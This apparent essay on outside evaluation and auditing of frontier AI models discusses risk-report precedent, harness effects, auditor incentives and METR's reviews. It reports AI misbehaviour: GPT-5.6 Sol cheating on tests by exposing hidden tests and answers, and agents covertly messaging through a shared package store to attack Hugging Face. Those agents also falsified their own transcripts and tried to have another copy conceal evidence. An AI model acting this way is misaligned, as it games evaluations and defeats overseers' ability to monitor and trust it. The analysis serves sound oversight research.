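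This last kind of evidence comes from real use, so no pre-release test can supply it. But it depends on people noticing misbehaviour, and the two models may share a flaw that makes misbehaviour harder to notice. Anthropic relied heavily on reading the models' written reasoning, and it disclosed that its training had probably discouraged both models from revealing harmful information there. If both learned to hide the same thing, Sonnet 3.7's clean record is weak evidence about Opus 4.

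METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) said that Opus 4 might pursue a bad goal, or recognise a test, without writing anything about it. Anthropic had first told METR that the training pressure on the model's reasoning was negligible, but after looking further found that it might not have been. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of experience with earlier models, so it relied on some of the same precedent as Anthropic. METR also complained that Anthropic's report didn't make clear how much weight it gave the continuity argument relative to the test results.

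METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective computing power went into Opus 4 than into Sonnet 3.7, and the public version of the report omits the figure. An outsider who accepts that the two models are close is therefore deferring to Anthropic on the fact that makes the precedent relevant.

To its credit, Anthropic listed the conditions under which the report would stop applying to a new model, and then applied the list to its own releases. It found that the report still covered Opus 4.1 after a lighter audit, but not Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, in part because both were better at noticing when they were being tested. Haiku models are Anthropic's smallest, so a larger model's record does not always cover a smaller one.

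The argument later broadened. METR (2026), reviewing the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, lists Anthropic's claim that dangerous, coherent goals are fairly unlikely to appear in any model the company trains in the near future using its "current standard practices". This claim relies on the track record of a training process rather than the similarity between two models. It is only as reliable as the company's ability to tell when its practices have changed in a way that matters.

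### Ten small steps

A developer that compares each new model with the last can end up accepting a level of risk it would never have agreed to at the start, even if every comparison is honest and no single increase looks alarming. Suppose it accepts any model that is at most 10% riskier than the one before. The risk could grow to about 2.6 times the original after ten steps (1.1¹⁰) and about 11 times after 25.

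Comparing each model only with its predecessor also makes the increase very hard to detect. Suppose the original model misbehaves in 1% of test runs and the next in 1.1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, testers would need about 163,000 runs of each model. They would need only about 1,100 runs of each to detect the difference between the original and the tenth model after it, which misbehaves in about 2.6% of runs. Keeping the original as a fixed point of comparison is an easy remedy.

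Anthropic's list of circumstances that call for a fresh look contains both kinds of limit. One limit is reached if a model has at least five times as much trial-and-error training as the *previous* model that the report covered, or a comparable jump in its initial training. Three fourfold increases in a row would each stay under that limit, although together they multiply the training by 64. Other limits are measured from Opus 4 itself, such as an improvement in reasoning worth three months of progress at the early-2025 pace, or failing less than half as often as Opus 4 on a sabotage test. Those limits would probably trigger a fresh look much sooner.

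The choice of comparison still matters in newer reports. Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes Anthropic's August 2026 report on an internal model "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5". The report reassures readers that this jump was smaller than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. That is useful to know, but if the earlier jump was unusually large, later ones can easily be smaller.

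The EU's rule could allow the same drift. A model that skipped outside evaluation because it resembled a reference model can apparently become the reference for the next one, since the European Commission's text doesn't require the reference to have been tested by outsiders. The allowance for minor gains could then apply again with each new model. The AI Office could prevent this by requiring comparison with the last model that outsiders tested.

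### A hip implant and its ancestors

American medicine has decades of experience with chains of this kind. When Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) broad powers over medical devices in 1976, it let most devices already on sale stay on the market. Under a procedure called 510(k), a manufacturer can sell a new device if the FDA finds it "substantially equivalent" to a legally marketed one, known as the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate and either the same technology or a different one that raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. Most applicants don't need to run a clinical trial, and a device cleared this way can serve as the predicate for the next.

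The ASR XL, a DePuy hip replacement in which a metal ball moves inside a metal cup, reached American patients this way. DePuy had not tested it in a clinical trial before selling it. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, traced its chain of predicates back through dozens of devices and more than five decades. The chain ended with hip implants sold before 1976, for which the FDA had never required proof of safety or effectiveness. It included early metal-on-metal designs that surgeons had given up because too many failed.

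DePuy recalled the ASR hips in 2010, after surgeons around the world had implanted about 93,000 of them. British data showed that about one ASR XL in eight needed replacing within five years. The FDA had cleared the devices in the chain because they were similar to older designs, without taking into account what surgeons had learned about those designs. American law bars using a device as a predicate if the FDA has taken it off the market or a court has ruled against it, but not if its maker has just stopped selling it.

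The EU's rule for AI similarly exempts older models, so one released before July 2025 can be a reference without a full assessment. The rule guards against the hip implant's problem better than 510(k) does, because it disqualifies a reference model if there is any reasonable ground for thinking it unsafe. But that protection works only if somebody is still studying the old model. Developers retire models quickly, and researchers have little reason to keep testing one that nobody uses.

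### Damage that came to seem normal

People lost track of old failures in the hip's case, whereas engineers at NASA knew about the damage and got used to it. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (Vaughan, 1996) reconstructs how NASA came to launch the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people on board.

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets against hot gas, and the design assumed that the gas would not damage them. In 1981 a ring came back from the second flight partly eroded. Engineers found that a ring could lose much more material and still seal, and they judged the risk acceptable. Erosion returned on later flights, and sometimes gas got past the first ring to the backup. Each time, engineers compared the damage with what they had already accepted, and each safe return made it look more tolerable. The night before Challenger's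 last launch, engineers at the company that built the boosters warned that cold would stiffen the rings. NASA managers challenged their evidence, which was incomplete, and the company's managers withdrew the objection.

Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. She found that the managers had mostly followed the rules, and that each decision looked reasonable compared with the one before it. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, identified the error in officials' argument that a ring eroded through a third of its radius still had a "safety factor of three". The rings weren't supposed to erode at all, so the damage was a sign that nobody understood the joint.

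An AI developer could make the same mistake with models that recognise tests. Suppose a model shows signs of recognising tests in 5% of test transcripts and causes no trouble after release. When the next model reaches 8%, the team should ask whether its tests still measure anything, since they were designed for models that don't recognise them. It may instead discuss whether three more percentage points matter. A developer can protect itself by writing down in advance which results would mean that its assumptions have failed.

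### What precedent saves

Precedent is still useful despite these failures, because the alternative is to test every model from scratch. SecureBio had four days to examine Astra, and evaluators with so little time can't take a month to retest a lightly modified version of a model they have just tested. The FDA clears roughly 3,000 devices a year through 510(k), many of them small improvements that would never reach patients if each needed a clinical trial.

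Precedent also makes decisions more consistent. A company that held back one model because it helped novices with pathogens will have to explain why it is releasing another that helps them just as much. Without the earlier case, managers could more easily adopt a more lenient rule just before a launch. Precedent can also help companies learn from others' failures, provided that the record includes them.

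A developer has good reason to rely on precedent when it has made a small change to a model that outsiders tested recently and thoroughly, and the harm in question would be easy to notice. It has much less reason after several such changes, or when the harm is rare and catastrophic.

### Borrowing from other industries

People who argue from other industries usually start with an impressive result, such as how rarely airliners crash, and recommend copying the institutions behind it. Copying them will work only if AI shares the conditions that made them succeed. Brundage and colleagues, who review several industries for lessons about auditing, say that none is a model to imitate in every respect.

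Aviation's safety record has been attributed to many overlapping measures, including advance approval of new design elements, flight tests, government research and compulsory accident reporting. Reporting should carry over well to AI, because developers can log what their models do, as a flight recorder does for an aircraft, and the EU's Code of Practice already commits signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days.

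Safety and profit are less closely aligned in AI than in aviation. A crash kills an airline's own customers and frightens the rest, so airlines mostly profit from being safe. A model that helps someone break into a hospital's computers may satisfy that customer, while the patients harmed aren't the developer's customers. Flight tests are also more informative than tests of AI models, because a model can behave better when it detects that it is being tested. And an aircraft design stays in service for decades, which gives its faults time to appear.

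Relying on precedent has caused trouble in aviation too. American regulators certified the Boeing 737 MAX as an amended version of an aircraft first approved in the 1960s. The MAX had new software that could push the nose down repeatedly because of one faulty sensor, and two crashes killed 346 people. Brundage and colleagues treat the case as a warning against letting manufacturers certify themselves, but it is equally a warning that a design's long history can distract attention from the one part that is new.

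**Food safety** relies on separate checks along the supply chain. Brundage and colleagues give the example of milk, which dairy cooperatives test raw, factories test again on arrival, and government inspectors sample at random. If one check misses contamination, another is likely to catch it, because the testers use different methods and have different incentives. AI developers could copy this by having different people test a model during training, before employees use it, and before and after release. Checks at the earlier stages might have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack.

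But food inspectors can draw on a century of science about what to look for, and even they can be fooled. In 2008, contaminated baby formula put thousands of Chinese infants in hospital. The standard test estimated protein by measuring nitrogen, so suppliers had added melamine, a nitrogen-rich industrial chemical, to watered-down milk. Extra checkpoints using the same test would have passed the same milk. AI evaluators run a similar risk when they all rely on a few well-known benchmarks, because a developer can train a model to do well on those without making it safer.

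Food companies can also recall a bad batch, though they rarely get all of it back in time. A developer that runs a model only on its own servers can switch the model off for everyone at once. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, it can't recall the model.

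## What can an outside evaluation of an AI model establish?

Unlike food inspectors, people who evaluate an AI model must decide for themselves much of what to look for and how much of it is dangerous, and their decisions can greatly change the result. In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that is worth following from start to finish because the evaluators were frank about the evaluation's weaknesses.

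### The claim and the access

METR assessed whether GPT-5.6 Sol could carry out AI research entirely without people, and whether it reached the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. A dangerous model can pass an evaluation like this if the danger is of a kind the evaluation doesn't cover. About two weeks after the report came out, copies of GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The report's conclusion about AI research may still have been correct. The evaluators had focused on what the model could do, which they considered the more important limit on catastrophe for current models, and had paid much less attention to how it tended to behave.

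OpenAI let the evaluators send tasks to the final model and receive its output through an API. It also gave them a "railfree" version without the usual guardrails, the model's raw chain of thought (its unedited written reasoning), a guide to setting up OpenAI's own coding software, and answers to a questionnaire. Without the railfree version, the evaluators could have mistaken a refusal for an inability. A dangerous model can also pass if evaluators test a different version from the one people will use, or if the developer gives wrong answers that nobody can check.

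### Getting the model to do its best

Evaluators then try to draw out the model's best performance, a step called elicitation. They write instructions, provide tools and build a harness, the software that passes tasks to the model and carries information from one step to the next. A mistake in any of these can make a capable model perform poorly, so a dangerous model may pass the evaluation.

Results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made of small games, give an idea of how much the harness matters. Players get no instructions and have to find out the rules and the goal by trying things. In September 2026 the benchmark's makers tested GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. In the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed, the model also keeps its hidden reasoning from earlier moves, and the software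 condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists scores for different amounts of reasoning, including these:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's best score was therefore either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning in OpenAI's harness beat Astra with maximum reasoning in the Standard one by 34 points. An evaluator who used only the Standard harness on the low setting would have reported 17.5% for a model that could score 99.9%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol in July. OpenAI has an interest in higher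 scores, but the later results for Astra suggest that it was right about the settings.

ARC Prize now reports both figures. The Standard harness puts every company's model under the same conditions, so it is the fairer way to compare them. The other harness shows how well a model performs with the tools its maker built for it. OpenAI used the 99.9% figure when it launched Astra, and many news reports compared it with the 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW, which had made this comparison itself, later explained that the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a large improvement.

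If a model scores too low on a hacking test, unlike on a set of games, the mistake could cause harm by leading a developer to release a model they would otherwise have held back. Safety evaluators should therefore care most about the best harness a determined user could build, even if using it makes models harder to compare.

A better harness won't help if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. METR noticed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment, so the model's good behaviour there is weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

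### Three scores for one model

The main measure in the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation was the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that it would complete half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the evaluators estimate this by giving the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people anywhere from a few minutes to a day and recording how often it finishes each one.

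GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested in the same harness. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would decide its mark. In another it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The time horizon depended almost entirely on how the evaluators scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
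|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (the usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

Each rule has some justification. Counting these attempts as failures seems fair because a model that steals the answer has not done the task. But the model might have managed the task honestly if it had tried, so this rule can make a capable model look weaker than it is. Counting them as successes credits the model with solving problems that it avoided. Leaving them out is a compromise, but it removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

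METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. If OpenAI had promised to hold back any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, the choice of scoring rule would have determined whether it could release GPT-5.6 Sol. The model would have passed under the usual rule and failed under either of the others.

### From a score to a judgement of risk

METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the Critical level. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which together suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. This was probably sensible, but an outsider who accepts the conclusion is relying mostly on the developer's own figures and on past trends.

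METR had better evidence for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model. It measured that model's time horizon at 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, which was in line with the trend. METR had already judged that modest improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to be dangerous in the ways it was considering, so it could describe GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as a low-risk step. With GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had no reliable measurement to show that the trend still held. A dangerous model could pass at this stage if it were the first to depart from the trend.

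OpenAI had also told the evaluators about incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported these incidents, because this suggested that the company would also notice something worse. It added that it might worry more if a future model misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. The evaluators said they cannot distinguish such a model from a safer one through traditional testing before release, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

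Finally, OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the report. METR says it understood that they were checking only for confidential information, and that it changed no conclusions because of their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat its work as formal oversight. Even if every earlier step goes well, a developer could keep an adverse finding private and leave the public believing that a dangerous model passed.

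### Why a success counts for more than a failure

If a model breaks into a well-defended test computer, it has that ability. This holds even if the evaluators had too little time or the wrong harness, because better conditions would only have made the model look more capable. If the model fails, it may lack the ability, but it may also have refused, run out of time or received poor instructions.

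An evaluation may also miss a dangerous capability by chance. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 1% of attempts. An evaluator who makes 100 attempts has a 37% chance of seeing no successes (0.99¹⁰⁰), and needs about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A criminal who makes 1,000 attempts will almost certainly succeed at least once. These figures assume that the evaluator's instructions are as good as the criminal's. If the model succeeds only when the task is phrased in a particular way, an evaluator who never thinks of that phrasing could see no successes, however many attempts they make.

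Evaluators still have to check that a success is genuine. Someone who looked only at final answers would have credited GPT-5.6 Sol with programming it never did, although its cheating did show that it could find and exploit weaknesses in the test. Success in a test also doesn't prove that the model would cause harm outside it, as the 2025 laboratory trial with novices suggests.

An evaluator can state quite firmly that a model *can* do something, but if the evaluation doesn't find an ability, the evaluator can say only that certain methods did not reveal it in the time available. This also makes it very hard to count false passes, where the model has an ability that the evaluation missed.

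### What more access can rule out

With more access to a model, evaluators can rule out some explanations for its failure. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes what each kind of access adds.

With **query-only access**, evaluators send the model prompts and read its output. This is enough to find dangers that appear readily, but they can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. It is also an unreliable way to find a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. Reading the raw chain of thought helps evaluators distinguish a model that can't do a task from one that is refusing or not trying, provided the chain of thought reflects the model's actual reasoning.

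**Versions without safeguards.** Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that block some prompts and answers. If a version with neither safeguard fails at a dangerous task, evaluators can rule out safeguards as the cause. This matters because attackers sometimes get past safeguards. Evaluators also have to test the finished product to find out how well its safeguards work.

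**Fine-tuning** means training the model further on a set of examples. It can reveal abilities that ordinary prompts miss, so a failure after fine-tuning is stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability. Testing this way is particularly useful when customers will be able to fine-tune the model themselves or when the developer plans to publish the weights. The result still depends on the quality of the evaluators' examples.

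**Internals.** Some evaluators can see the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, which lets them estimate how likely a rare answer is without waiting for it to appear. Evaluators with full access can also inspect and alter the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes a prompt. This lets them look for signs of deception that never appear in the output, or test whether changing the activations brings out hidden behaviour. It is then much harder for a model to pass by giving innocent answers, though evaluators who find no deception may have looked for the wrong signs.

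Full access also carries the greatest risk that somebody will copy the model or learn trade secrets. Developers can reduce this risk by having evaluators work on company premises or through an API that keeps the weights on the company's servers.

Evaluators who can read internal test reports and incident records, and question the people who wrote them, can find out whether the developer already knows of a problem and whether it published only its favourable results. A developer may offer much less. Charnock and colleagues mention an evaluation in which OpenAI only assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own. An evaluator who receives such an assurance has to trust the developer about something the documents could have settled.

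One kind of access can't fully replace another. An evaluator who has read every document about the training data may still miss a backdoor that inspecting the network would have revealed. Extra access is also of little use without time to use it. The EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week at most. In that time, evaluators can run tests they have already built but can rarely design new ones or repeat those that went wrong.

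### Four levels of assurance

Even a perfect evaluation of one model may reveal little about the company that made it. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to treat a finding about one part as though it applied to the whole. A company may run a riskier model internally alongside a well-behaved public one, change a filter after the audit, or combine components that are safe separately but dangerous together. It may also protect its public product well while leaving the model's weights easy to steal.

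To show readers how many such mistakes an audit could have caught, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | Time and access | Can detect | May still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, some non-public information | Dangers that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment |
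| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some access to internals, internal documents, staff interviews | Careless practice; selective reporting of favourable results | Problems in areas the auditors did not sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to all models, authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampered hardware |
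| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, surprise inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including quite small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

At AAL-1, the auditors mostly believe what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, for example by repeating some of the company's tests, but they still assume that nobody is actively deceiving them. AAL-4 is meant for situations where neither side trusts the other, such as an agreement between the United States and China.

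AAL-3 and AAL-4 audits do not yet exist. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged neither technically and organisationally feasible, but thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon. One obstacle is that auditors would need a trustworthy record of how a company uses all its computing power, since the company could otherwise train a model without telling them. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate, very roughly, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. Several co-authors work for organisations that would gain business from such audits, but the cost would be small for companies that spend billions on computing.

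The GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation looks closest to AAL-1. An announcement that a model "passed an outside evaluation" is not a reason to assume more than AAL-1 unless the evaluators say what else they examined.

### Six days at OpenAI

Outside evaluators can also investigate what models have already done. On 29 July 2026 METR agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions about the attack on Hugging Face, including which models took part, how they reasoned, and whether they had worked together or hidden their actions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports the results. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR investigated with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, because the company invited them back twice to fill gaps in the evidence.

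The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but they found a way to leave messages in a shared store of software packages.

On the first visit, the investigators worked with about 280 transcripts of individual agents' runs, which OpenAI had selected. They received the full record of the message board only late on the last day. On the second visit, they checked how complete the transcripts were by drawing 100 messages at random and looking for the agents that had sent them. They could trace only three of the 15 messages that concerned the attack. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the relevant activity.

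For the third visit, OpenAI used a simple search to find every agent that had used the main message board, which brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts. The investigators then traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that sent them, and nearly all the others to an agent whose transcript they had. Any auditor can use this method to test whether the records a developer supplied are representative, if there is a second set of records to compare them with.

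The fuller evidence changed the findings. The investigators did not discover until the third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. One transcript showed a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST" because the agent had secretly substituted another command. METR found such substitutions in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the substitutions it found were small, obvious trials, but subtler ones might have escaped notice. If the inquiry had ended after two days, readers would not have learned that the main evidence was partly unreliable.

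Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators delegated most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, using about $400,000 of computing that OpenAI provided for free. They also made mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third summarised an attempt to slip malicious code into Hugging Face's software without making clear that the attempt was deceptive.

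GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model had lied in its analysis. The investigators spot-checked what they could, but acknowledged that they had to defer substantially to the AI agents. Nobody could have examined so much material in six days without them.

The inquiry nevertheless established a great deal:

- About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.
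- Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and most of the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. An evaluation limited to OpenAI's public models would have missed the main participant.
- Many of the agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym's creators estimate that no one can complete 30–40% of its tasks through the specified flaw.
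- The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked. They had found a way to generate the flags within hours, but their written reasoning shows that they expected a check on how they had obtained them. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI was not running that check, so the agents could have had full marks by submitting the flags.
- Agents often noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and a few declined particular steps. The investigators found between three and six that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

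The evidence for the message board and the attack is strong, because the messages survive. The finding that agents rarely tried to avoid detection by *humans* is much weaker, because it depends on AI readers having found nothing worse in a huge set of records, some of which the agents had altered.

The agreement with OpenAI also limited what the investigators could examine. They did not study how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. METR had acknowledged that an investigation covering such questions could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

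OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report beyond the scope and terms of the inquiry. The private version had over 100 word-for-word extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted in the report.

METR's investigators also disclosed that, although no contract required it, they had weighed whether their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to examine future incidents. They said this concern affected some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, but they stood by their substantive conclusions. Few auditors would admit this, but readers still can't tell which passages would have been different without this concern.

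## Does it matter who chooses and pays the auditor?

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack worried that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again. An auditor that depends on its clients' fees has even more to lose from a harsh report. Nobody has yet run an experiment on how to pay AI evaluators, so the best evidence comes from older industries.

### Why leniency pays

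Suppose a factory hires an auditor and can hire a different one next year. An auditor who reports a violation may lose the client, while one known to be lenient will attract others. But a lenient auditor also risks exposure. If it cares only about money, it will file a false report whenever

G > p × L

where G is the value of the business that leniency wins, p is the chance that somebody discovers the false report, and L is what discovery would cost the auditor. As an invented example, if leniency is worth $100,000 and losing its licence would cost the auditor $1 million, it will be honest only if the chance of discovery is above 10%.

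Concern for their reputations doesn't always keep auditors honest. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which ignored signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts and earning millions from it in consulting fees.

Some researchers think the problem is psychological, and that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests can't stay impartial even if they try. If so, changing how auditors are paid might do little good. An experiment in India tested whether such a change would help.

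### An experiment with 473 factories

Since 1996, the most polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit of their air and water pollution. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to take measurements on three visits a year. There were safeguards on paper, such as the regulator's power to strike off an auditor for filing false reports and a rule that no auditor could serve the same factory for more than three years in a row.

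Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in their sample, cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were evidently skipping some measurements. The regulator considered the reports so unreliable that it barely reviewed them, so false ones were likely to go unnoticed.

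With the regulator's help, the researchers tried a different system in 2009 and 2010. They randomly assigned 233 factories to the new system, and another 240 kept the old one. The new system made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to accept it.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
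3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-measurements. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also re-measured pollution at some of the factories under the old system. For soot and dust, auditors had reported 93% of factories as within the legal limit, and 73% as between 75% and 100% of the limit. The researchers found only 19% in that range and 59% over the limit. Auditors had apparently been inventing readings that were low enough to pass but not suspiciously low.

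The table gives the approximate share of all readings, for air and water together, that fell within the limit:

| | According to auditors | According to re-measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 85% | 56% |
| New system | 67% | 62% |

The new system reduced the gap between the auditors' figure and the re-measured one from about 29 percentage points to about 5. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance under the new system. The improvement therefore did not come merely from attracting more honest auditors. Better incentives could largely overcome any loyalty these auditors felt to their clients.

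About six months after the last audits, pollution was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system. The improvement was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories. A few extremely dirty factories under the old system account for part of the difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

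The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit. Factories cleaned up when an honest report was likely to lead to a severe penalty. Similarly, an honest evaluation of an AI model may change little if nobody will act on it.

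### Which change made the difference?

The experiment can't separate the effects of the four changes, because every factory under the new system got all of them. The researchers had too few factories to test each change separately. They did find two clues.

When auditors began to be paid for accuracy, the pollution they reported under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one. The bonus probably made them more honest, but it started for all of them at the same time, so another change at that time could have contributed. Auditors who had recently had a client's readings re-measured also became more accurate at factories under the old system, even though those factories still chose and paid them. This finding is tentative, but it suggests that the fear of being caught can improve an audit even if the client pays for it.

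Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes also depend on one another. Without re-measurement, an auditor could keep the higher fee and do no more work, or take a bribe. But re-measurement would achieve less if factories could still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still be valuable. The experiment is therefore strong evidence for the whole package but weak evidence for changing only who pays.

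The researchers very roughly estimated the cost of the new system at $1,300 per factory and the benefit at $7,300. They also warned that the results might fade after two years, for instance if the people who re-measured began to collude with the auditors.

### When the borrowers began to pay

A change in the credit-rating business shows the effect of payment alone more clearly. Rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Standard and Poor's (S&P) charged investors for its ratings until July 1974, when it began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Its rival Moody's had made the same switch four years earlier. In *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, so that a change in the economy or the bonds would affect both agencies' ratings.

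When investors paid S&P, it gave lower ratings than Moody's. After S&P began charging bond issuers instead, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. In a 2011 summary, Jiang and colleagues put the average rise at about a fifth of a rating category, which lowered the interest rate borrowers paid by about a tenth of a percentage point. Ratings rose only for bonds likely to bring S&P higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating, which a general change in S&P's methods would not easily explain.

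The effect was much smaller than the false reporting in Gujarat. The comparison also doesn't show which ratings were more accurate, since S&P may have been too strict when investors paid. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) summarises preliminary evidence that ratings paid for by investors are biased towards the positions those investors hold. This bias was weaker for companies whose investors were more sophisticated.

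The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, argues that credit ratings give a stronger and less biased signal when the borrower pays for them than under the alternatives. It points out that even in the mortgage markets at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis, higher-rated securities defaulted less often than lower-rated ones. But an agency that rated every security one grade too high would still rank them correctly. That ranking may be enough for an investor choosing between two bonds, but someone deciding whether to release an AI model needs to know whether it is safe enough.

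An auditor's owners can also influence its judgement. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015), in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, studied 2001 to 2010, when two shareholders together owned about 23.5% of Moody's. Moody's gave more favourable ratings than S&P did to companies in which those shareholders had important investments. An AI evaluator who used to work for a developer and still owns shares in it has a similar conflict, even if somebody else pays for the evaluation.

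### A reviewer who had not read the reports

An auditor with no financial reason to be lenient can still do a poor job. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most probably ignited on a very hot pipe. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's dangers are under control.

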